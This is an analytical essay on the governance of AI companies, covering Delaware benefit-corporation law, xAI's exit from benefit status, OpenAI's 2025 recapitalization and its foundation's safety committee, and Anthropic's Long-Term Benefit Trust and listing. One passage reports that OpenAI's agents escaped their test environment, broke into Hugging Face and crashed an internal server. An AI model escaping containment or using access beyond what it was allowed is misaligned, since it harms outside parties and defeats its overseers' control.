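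Lawmakers wanted to encourage companies to become PBCs. Before the amendments, stockholders who objected to a conversion could demand that the company pay them the appraised value of their shares in cash. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) reports that this right often deterred ordinary companies from becoming PBCs, and the amendments removed it. Delaware's changes made the form more attractive to adopt but also made the commitment easier to abandon. At the time, almost all other states with similar laws required a two-thirds vote.

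A company can write a higher threshold into its own certificate, but few do. Dammann found that only four of the 19 listed PBCs required a supermajority to give up the status or change the stated benefit. Thirteen of the other 15 had supermajority rules for other parts of their charters, so they knew how to protect a provision but did not protect their public benefit commitments this way. He nevertheless advises lawmakers to wait before tightening the rules. Companies with more experienced law firms tended to have stronger commitments, and he thinks practice may improve without new legislation.

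### xAI's exit

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, shows how quietly a company can give up benefit corporation status. Musk formed it in Nevada on March 9, 2023, according to state records in SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023). As a Nevada benefit corporation, it committed itself to "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder reported that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of how well the company kept this commitment and a published report on its public impact. Both requirements went further than Delaware's.

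xAI gave up its public benefit status by May 2024, about fourteen months after its formation. The public learned of this only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI beside Anthropic as an AI company that had chosen the benefit form. In 2024, the same year that xAI dropped the status, Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning a charitable mission.

At the trial in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer brought up xAI, and Musk confirmed that it was a for-profit business. Benefit corporations are for-profit businesses too. Piedmont Exedra reports that when the lawyer asked why he had never formed a nonprofit to pursue AGI, Musk answered, "I did. I created OpenAI."

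SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reports that xAI and the social network X, which shared a parent company, by then carried billions of dollars in debt and faced growing regulatory scrutiny because xAI's chatbot, Grok, had spread sexualized images. SpaceX listed an Irish data protection inquiry among the risks in its filing for a share sale, according to The Jerusalem Post.

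A benefit corporation could have released the same chatbot, and its directors could have defended the decision as a reasonable balance between profit and purpose, so the change of legal form should not be blamed for these problems. But the public clearly lost the yearly assessment and report, which might have drawn attention to the risks of Grok's image tools before regulators did.

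## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the powers of its foundation

In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The commercial arm would become a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers, and it would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

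OpenAI wanted to restructure for more than capital. It said its existing structure did not allow the board to directly consider the interests of those financing the mission, or let the nonprofit easily do more than control the company. The first limit was an intended part of the 2019 design, since OpenAI had told investors in writing that the mission came before their returns.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He asked how OpenAI would divide the voting rights, and he worried that having a well-funded nonprofit alongside it would give the public benefit corporation too much freedom to become a "normal company". Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had already opened a review in October 2024, when news of the plan first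 came out.

### Musk's bid and the reversal

On February 10, 2025, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Nolan noted that the offer could complicate the conversion (*Elon Musk’s $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems*, 2025). The board unanimously rejected the bid within the week (Ghaffary and Metz, *‘OpenAI is not for sale’*, 2025).

Musk's failed bid mattered because it put a price on what the nonprofit was about to give up. In January, the Financial Times had reported that the nonprofit might receive a stake worth about $30 billion. His offer was more than three times as high, which made that figure hard to defend as fair, even to people who doubted his motives.

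A week after Musk's bid, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites this report in a footnote. The foundation's present power over the board may therefore have begun partly as a defense against Musk. The motive doesn't change the foundation's legal rights, but a foundation can block outsiders without being independent of the company's management.

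In April, the attorneys general received the open letter by Hedley and colleagues and a separate petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. OpenAI changed course on May 5 and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes it to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her California colleague, Rob Bonta.

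Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions". The revised plan still removed the return caps. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen later urged both officials to reject a version that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. The group argued that the whole enterprise had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

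### What the nonprofit received

California Attorney General Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on October 27, 2025. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the recapitalization. The OpenAI Foundation received about 26 percent of OpenAI Group, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors 47 percent. The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the company.

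Not For Private Gain compares the result with the structure it replaced and with the plan that OpenAI had dropped. The main differences are these:

| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the whole business | None beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appoints the PBC's directors and must approve safety decisions |
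| Decisions in which the mission comes before profit | All | None | Safety and security only |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | Only through its other powers |
| Nonprofit's shares | About 2 percent, by a 2023 report | About 9 to 19 percent, by a January 2025 report | 26 percent and a warrant |
| Profits above the investors' caps | All to the nonprofit | None | None |

The warrant is a right to further shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that threshold when the warrant expires, the more shares the foundation gets. To reach the threshold, the price would have to grow by about 16.6 percent a year. The company's total value would have to grow faster than that if it kept issuing shares.

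OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. If it works like an ordinary warrant paid out in shares, with ten times the starting price as the purchase price, the payout is simple to calculate. For a warrant on *N* shares and a final price *k* times the starting price, the foundation would receive

N × (1 − 10/k)

shares if *k* is above 10, and nothing otherwise. It would get 9 percent of the shares if the price rose elevenfold and half of them if it rose twentyfold. But a person involved in the restructuring talks told The Information that the foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars at a company valuation of $5 trillion. That is about ten times the 2025 valuation, where the formula gives almost nothing, so the actual terms may be much more generous near the threshold.

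Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the trigger rewards speed and could bias the foundation's decisions about releasing models. As OpenAI describes it, only the price at the end of the 15 years counts, so a delay of a few months in 2026 should cost the foundation very little. The concern is stronger for choices that affect the company's long-run size, and it would grow as 2040 approached if the price were close to a threshold worth hundreds of billions.

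### OpenAI's Class N stock

The foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N stock, which is separate from the company's ordinary shares. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), as long as the foundation holds this stock, only its board can appoint directors of OpenAI Group, and the board can also remove them.

The PBC also needs the foundation's written approval before it does any of the following:

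- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- change the mission stated in its certificate of incorporation
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create new kinds of stock that vote on directors, with some exceptions for its ordinary Class B shares
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm

These approvals protect the foundation from losing its position against its will, but it can still give that position up, because the memorandum lets its board decide whether to relinquish the Class N stock.

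Not For Private Gain found in the PBC's certificate that shareholders, as well as the foundation, can remove directors. This takes a two-thirds vote, and shareholders other than the foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. With the stakes of October 2025, and assuming that every share votes, removing a director whom the foundation supports would take about 90 percent of the votes outside the foundation. Investors would need Microsoft's support to reach that, since the remaining shareholders had only 47 percent of all shares. Even if they succeeded, they could not choose the replacement, so the foundation could appoint somebody with the same views. The provision therefore lets Microsoft and the other investors put pressure on individual directors, but not take over the board.

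### The mission and safety decisions

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. In the earlier example of a model that could help criminals attack hospitals, an ordinary PBC board could lawfully count the shareholders' expected gain of $1.5 billion in favor of an early release, but OpenAI Group's directors could not. They could still argue that the revenue would pay for research that serves the mission, and an outsider would find it hard to prove that this was not their real reason.

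The rule's scope depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. Under the memorandum, these issues include every decision of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee and the PBC board's decisions on the same matters, but the memorandum gives no general definition. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions in which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. Prices, access for poor countries and the division of AI's economic gains also fall outside any natural meaning of "safety and security". On those questions OpenAI Group is an ordinary PBC, so the rule addresses commercial misuse that endangers people but largely leaves out misuse that keeps AI's benefits from being broadly shared.

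The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, and its chair may not sit on the PBC's board. It oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models. It can require changes, "up to and including halting the release of models", even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit release. The two organizations also had to sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's safety decisions. The attorney general gets a copy of the contract, but OpenAI has not published it or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

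The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a model delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this encouraging, although the public doesn't know which models were involved or why the committee wanted more time. Two delays are modest evidence, but no public record shows that the old board ever held back a product.

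### Notice to the attorneys general

The foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to its mission or a reduction of the Class N rights. The same applies to moving either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the foundation's expense. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

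An attorney general who objects to a change after receiving notice would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court to stop it. Notice does let the official learn of the change while there is still time to act, whereas the public learned of xAI's exit from benefit corporation status more than a year after it happened. The three-week notice period is short for a transaction worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not begin until the foundation has supplied all the material facts.

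OpenAI also agreed to meet regularly with Bonta's office and to publish a report at least once a year on the PBC's progress toward its mission. Delaware's PBC statute requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. California's memorandum can end only if both sides agree in writing.

### Who ordinarily decides on a release

The foundation's committee can stop a release but does not normally make the decision. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that chief executive Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough.

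The company therefore releases a model unless the committee intervenes, and the committee can do so only if it learns of the danger in time. Its members are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employed anyone to help them supervise the company. The memorandum would let the foundation demand such help, because the PBC must provide staff, research and models without charge. If the two disagree about what the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", without describing it as a supervisor.

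Another limit became apparent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their closed environment during internal tests and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's disclosures and other reports, writes that about 700 AI agents took part. On June 27, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4 the agents brought down one of OpenAI's internal servers. OpenAI fixed the server and restarted the tests three days later.

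The power to halt a release was of no use because no release took place. The committee's authority over development practices probably did cover the tests, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether staff told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. Not For Private Gain rates the PBC as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that puts the mission first. The concern is fair, but the incident alone doesn't show whether the PBC broke that rule, since employees may have resumed the tests because they misjudged the danger rather than for profit.

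### Assets and grants

The foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on its tax filing. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity, plus rights to shares worth about $26.8 billion. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations that year, roughly one dollar for every $4,000 of its year-end assets.

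That ratio understates the foundation's generosity, because the foundation had owned the shares for only two months and could not easily sell them. The 2026 figures are more informative. In March the foundation announced that it would spend at least $1 billion within a year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same New York Times report.

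US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so the rule does not bind it, but 5 percent of its assets would be more than $8 billion. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) committed the foundation to spending $25 billion on health and "AI resilience", meaning protection against the risks of AI, but set no deadline. At $1 billion a year, spending that amount would take 25 years. Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have something he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is even roughly right, the foundation should be spending faster, because its purpose is to make AGI go well.

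The foundation's grants can also benefit OpenAI Group. In June 2026 the foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain notes that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their commercial businesses. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid, the foundation's contribution saved the company's other shareholders money.

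### Whether the charity was paid enough

The nonprofit gave up the profits above the investors' caps and much of its control, and critics say it got too little in return. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion, and highly valuable control rights. He compares the outcome to talking a mugger down from all your money to half of it. Fortune (2025) reported the objection that profits meant for a charitable purpose could go to investors, founders and employees.

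OpenAI answers that independent financial advisers advised the foundation's board, which approved the terms unanimously. Altman had already called the change "not a sale". Attorney General Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal. Attorney General Bonta agreed not to object, on the basis that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, but he relied on information from OpenAI and reserved the right to act if that information proved wrong.

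Whether the charity got enough for the residual depends on the size of the caps and the likelihood of enormous profits, as the earlier comparison with a flat share showed. Outsiders cannot settle the question because OpenAI has published neither the final caps nor the full terms of the warrant. Not For Private Gain says that the result would be welcome if the shares and the warrant together came close to the expected value of the old claim, and that otherwise the public has lost.

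Musk's $97.4 billion bid offers a rough check. It was 62 percent of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, but only 29 percent of the $340 billion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly raising money when he made the offer. By the second measure, the foundation ended up with nearly as large a share as Musk had offered to pay for, plus the warrant, and it kept the right to appoint the board. This supports OpenAI's side of the argument. But this was a rival's opening bid, and Musk may have offered less than he thought the nonprofit was worth.

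Control is harder to price, because its value to the charity lies in what the charity can prevent. Hedley and colleagues had argued that no sum could replace it. The attorneys general partly addressed this objection by preserving the nonprofit's powers where safety is at stake. The foundation lost the right to run the business for the mission on all other matters and to decide what happens to AGI. No public document has yet assigned a separate value to that loss.

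The directors who approved the exchange for the charity also controlled the company whose investors benefited, and nearly all of them later served on the new company's board. Their unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence that the price was right, though their dual role doesn't prove it was wrong.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

When the recapitalization closed, the foundation had nine directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. OpenAI said it wanted "to avoid fragmented governance". The overlap is convenient for the company, but it undermines the foundation's main power, which is to remove OpenAI Group's directors. Directors who thought OpenAI Group was neglecting its mission would have to conclude that they were neglecting it themselves and vote to remove themselves.

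Directors who sit on both boards must serve only the mission when acting for the foundation. When acting for the PBC, they must also weigh profit, except in safety and security matters. OpenAI agreed to train them once a year in keeping these duties separate, and the PBC's own chief compliance officer helps give the training. Ellen Aprill, the charity law scholar who analyzed the 2023 crisis, told Stokel-Walker that the protections are stronger than in the earlier proposals, but said of these directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

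A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's board decides for itself whether a director has such a relationship. Not For Private Gain counts a majority of the directors as entangled with OpenAI's business, for instance because they run companies that are significant customers. Two more people who run such companies, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined the boards of the PBC and the foundation in July 2026.

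Kolter, by contrast, has no seat on the PBC's board, but he may attend all its meetings and must receive everything its directors regularly receive. He can therefore see what the company is planning without owing any duty to its shareholders. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, became the second director to serve only on the foundation's board and observe the PBC's. OpenAI had promised to have a second such director within a year of the recapitalization, and Christiano joined about a month before the deadline. California's memorandum asked for a "current" foundation director, which on a literal reading meant somebody already on the board in October 2025. But a newcomer with Christiano's background probably serves the purpose better than an existing director who had stepped down from the PBC's board would have.

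Larry Summers, who had sat on both boards, resigned in November 2025. If nobody else has left, Kolter and Christiano are two of eleven foundation directors. They cannot remove a PBC director or block a sale of control without support from people who sit on both boards. The other directors could narrow the committee's authority if they notified the attorney general first. Two directors who sit only on the foundation's board can ensure that the foundation hears an independent view and that someone has a clear duty to speak up, but they can't make the foundation act on that view.

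### What a stock market listing would change

On the day the recapitalization closed, Altman said a listing was "the most likely path" for the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026, and reports suggest it will sell shares in 2027 or sooner.

Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy write in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that OpenAI would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organizations, which asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator of US share sales, to ensure that OpenAI discloses the risks of this structure to investors. They also report that Bonta's office has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI.

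A public listing would not by itself remove the Class N stock, and any change that weakened that stock would need the foundation's approval. But the foundation's 26 percent stake would shrink if the company issued new shares or if the foundation sold some of its own to fund grants. Aguilar and Bracy observe that the foundation could sell every ordinary share and still control the board. Its control would then be less secure, because investors could more easily assemble the two-thirds vote needed to remove directors, perhaps without Microsoft. The foundation would also no longer lose money when the company's shares fell, which would make it freer to put safety first but would give other shareholders more reason to resent its decisions.

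A stock market listing would probably help the public learn about the committee's contract, which OpenAI has so far kept private. Buyers will want to know who can halt OpenAI's products and on what grounds, so the prospectus may have to describe the contract.

### Foundation-owned companies elsewhere

Foundations also control some large listed companies. In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation held about 28 percent of the shares of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic, but about 77 percent of the votes. That October, after the company had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, the foundation demanded a faster overhaul of the board than the directors would accept. The chair and six other directors announced that they would leave, and the foundation's chair became chair of the company's board in November.

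Hershey, the American chocolate maker, belongs in large part to a charitable trust that funds a school for poor children. In 2002 the trustees, who held about three-quarters of the votes, decided to sell the company so that the trust would not depend on a single stock. Pennsylvania's attorney general argued in court that a sale would harm the local community and obtained an injunction. The trustees then dropped the plan. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated from share-price movements that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth, including about $850 million of the trust's.

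The Hershey case shows that an attorney general can stop a charity from giving up control of a company, and that this can be expensive for the charity. The trade-off is different at OpenAI because the OpenAI Foundation exists to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, and control of OpenAI is useful for that purpose apart from any financial return. Hershey's trust exists to pay for a school, which it can do with any investment.

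The broadest evidence on foundation ownership comes from Denmark, where Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied it for decades. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Caspar Rose, 2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did no worse than others, although their main owners had no personal claim on the profits. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, carried less debt and survived longer than companies with other kinds of owners. According to a widely quoted figure from this research, about 60 percent of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with about 10 percent of others.

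Foundation ownership probably doesn't explain the whole difference in survival. Founders tend to leave a company to a foundation once it has succeeded, so the studies compare proven businesses with many that were always likely to fail. The studies also measure profits, debt and stability, but not whether a foundation would hold back a profitable product because it might harm the public, as the OpenAI Foundation may have to do. Even at Novo Nordisk, the foundation stepped in over commercial performance, not over a conflict between profit and the public interest.

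The Danish findings suggest that a company can prosper without a profit-seeking owner in charge, which counts against the fear that OpenAI's foundation must ruin its business. The findings apply less well to OpenAI, however, because it depends on outside capital. The foundations also differ in how much their boards overlap with their companies' boards. Most of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's board members did not sit on the company's board, so they could force out seven directors without voting on their own jobs.

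## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. It has no financial stake in the company, and its trustees do not sit on the board. Anthropic planned a body of this kind from its founding in 2021, when its investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic and its lawyers looked for weaknesses in the design and searched for members.

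### A stockholder with no interest in profit

Anthropic explained its reasoning for the trust in 2023. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with an AI company over prices and terms, but people who never deal with the company can't bargain over the harm it does them. Laws often address such harm, as they do for pollution, but Anthropic thought AI was developing faster than the law. Because Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, its directors could weigh harm to outsiders, but they didn't have to answer to those outsiders because only stockholders could elect, remove or sue them.

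Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", which votes on directors but gains nothing when the company makes money. Anthropic intended the trust for extreme cases. For example, the trust could make sure that the company's leaders had an incentive to check new models for catastrophic risks, even if a rival might reach the market first. Anthropic did not expect the trust to interfere in ordinary business, where it thought safety and commercial success usually supported each other.

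The LTBT is also unusual in being a purpose trust, a form allowed in Delaware in which trustees serve a stated purpose. In most trusts, the trustees manage property for particular people, who can take them to court. The LTBT's purpose matches Anthropic's own, so its trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company balances profit against the responsible development of AI and the interests of the people it affects.

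*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, gives the fullest description of the trust's terms. They were Anthropic's outside lawyers on the project, so they are a good source on the design but not neutral judges of it. They report that the company can enforce the trust in court, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough, but they mention no such right for the public.

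The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a way to make trustees accountable to one another. However, short terms also let a majority quietly drop a colleague who disagrees with it by waiting a few months for that person's term to end.

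The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. It must also notify the trust before taking certain major steps. But the trust's main power comes from its Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove directors.

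### A majority that lasted five weeks

In 2023 Anthropic's board had five seats. The trust was to elect one director at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. It could elect a majority within four years regardless of how much the company raised. Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested design and thought that outside checks would matter more as its AI affected more people.

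The trust's first appointee, the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps, joined the board in about May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later, and then Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. His appointment gave the trust's appointees a majority of the board, which then had seven seats, for the first time, almost three years after Anthropic had created the Class T stock.

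Directors elected by the trust held a majority of Anthropic's board for just over five weeks. Kreps stepped down in May, and the trust had not filled his seat by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post analyzing the company's certificate of incorporation. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. The certificate then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So for more than four months the trust was entitled to a majority, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have decided most questions on which the two groups split evenly.

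The trust has had high turnover. Of the first five trustees, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still serving in October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists three other trustees: Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a defense and foreign policy think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, was no longer a trustee.

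Bernanke and Stubbs had both joined within about five months of the stock market listing. New trustees can bring fresh judgment, but they depend heavily on the company for information, and most of these trustees also have demanding jobs elsewhere.

### How the listing changed control

Until the listing in November 2026, common stockholders elected two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Investors with preferred stock elected a third, Yasmin Razavi. Anthropic had created that seat in 2023 to give investors a voice on the board.

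Investors no longer have a separate board seat. Holders of Class F and Class A stock elect all three directors whom the trust does not choose, and the co-founders' single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. The following month, the company asked its shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

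Founder control of this sort is common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. Founders of promising companies are in the best position to demand control, so these returns don't show that founder control made the companies successful. But they help explain why investors accept shares with so little influence. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote.

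The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A serious split among the founders is therefore the main situation in which ordinary investors could decide an election.

A founder leaves the group by quitting the company, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. But founders can give away 98 percent of their shares without losing control, which lets them keep their promise to give most of their shares to charity. A founder who had done that would have less reason to put profit first. But at the time of the October filing, each founder owned about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, which put them in a very different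 financial position from the trustees.

The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. Only about a third of the directors would face election each year, which would slow a hostile buyer. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, with the trust taking over once enough of them have left.

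On paper, the listing left the trust's four board seats unchanged. But according to a chart in Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, one of the four also requires approval from a party the chart does not name. If that party is close to management, the trust can choose only three of the seven directors on its own.

Anthropic is also exempt from some of Nasdaq's rules. Because the trust elects most of the board, the company counts as a "controlled company" and does not need an independent nominating committee. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. Zinner reports that the trustees must notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee. This gives Amodei, one of the executives the trust helps oversee, a chance to object early, though not a veto.

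The business partners who hold Anthropic's Class N stock have no vote in any of this, including the election of directors. They include two of the company's largest suppliers, Amazon and Google, whose stakes Zinner puts at 14.6 percent and 13.4 percent. Their shares generally become voting Class A stock only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

Withholding votes from suppliers removes only one source of their influence. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but it still affected the outcome by offering jobs to OpenAI's staff. Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers determine when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner adds that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

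### Who could delay a profitable model

In the earlier example of a model that could help criminals attack hospitals, suppose Anthropic's management wants to release the model immediately, but some staff want to spend six months on safeguards first.

Executives and staff decide how Anthropic builds, trains and sells its models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. It is less clear when managers have to bring a release to the board. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board. The directors might therefore have to ask for a vote themselves, which would require them to know about the danger.

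They could insist once they knew, because the board can dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust.

A full board of seven needs four votes to order a delay. If the three directors elected by stockholders all favored release, the trust's four directors would all have to vote for a delay. If one of the trust's seats were empty, the vote could be tied three to three, and under the certificate in force before the listing, Dario Amodei could then have broken the tie in favor of release.

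The trustees could ask for the test results and tell the directors what they thought. If one of the trust's directors had voted for release, the trustees could remove that director and elect someone else. They could not order the delay, and they could not properly demand a promise from the new director, because directors have a duty to inform themselves and use their own judgment.

All this takes time. The trustees had left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months, and a company racing its rivals could start selling the model long before the trustees found a replacement. Their right to advance notice might not help. According to loops, it covers steps such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Transferring a model probably means handing over the model itself, not selling customers access to it.

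The LTBT is therefore poorly suited to stopping a particular release, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can do so directly. It is better suited to choosing careful directors before a dispute begins, or to replacing a board that has neglected safety for a year. The trustees can also influence directors without intervening, because a director who wants to keep the seat has a reason to consider what the trustees would think.

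The structure protects managers who want to hold back a model from investors who want it on sale. Public stockholders can't remove the directors chosen by the trust, and the founders can outvote them on the other three seats. A cautious chief executive is therefore better protected at Anthropic than at almost any other listed company. The structure gives the public much less protection against a chief executive who wants to rush a release.

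### Who can change or end the trust

Anthropic built in a way to overrule the trustees from the start. In 2023 it called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct the design if it turned out badly. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make major changes:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on a change, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. After that, the trustees would have been negotiating largely with people they had chosen.
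- A large enough majority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

The majority required for an override was to rise as the trust gained power, because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections and have more at stake. Published accounts of the override disagree, mainly because the rule changed.

| Period | What it took to overrule the trustees |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 to November 2025 | 75 percent of a defined group of voting shares, or an alternative based on majorities of the founders' stock and preferred stock |
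| 2026, before the listing | A reported 85 percent, although the public certificate contained no override |
| Since the listing | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus |

The details of the first rule come from Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an online reference. People often quote only the 75 percent figure, which makes the trust look safer than it was, because the founders could use the alternative route without needing 75 percent if they agreed with enough of the preferred investors.

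An 85 percent threshold would have let holders of just over 15 percent of the votes block a change, compared with just over 25 percent under the old threshold. The increase fits the plan Anthropic announced in 2023.

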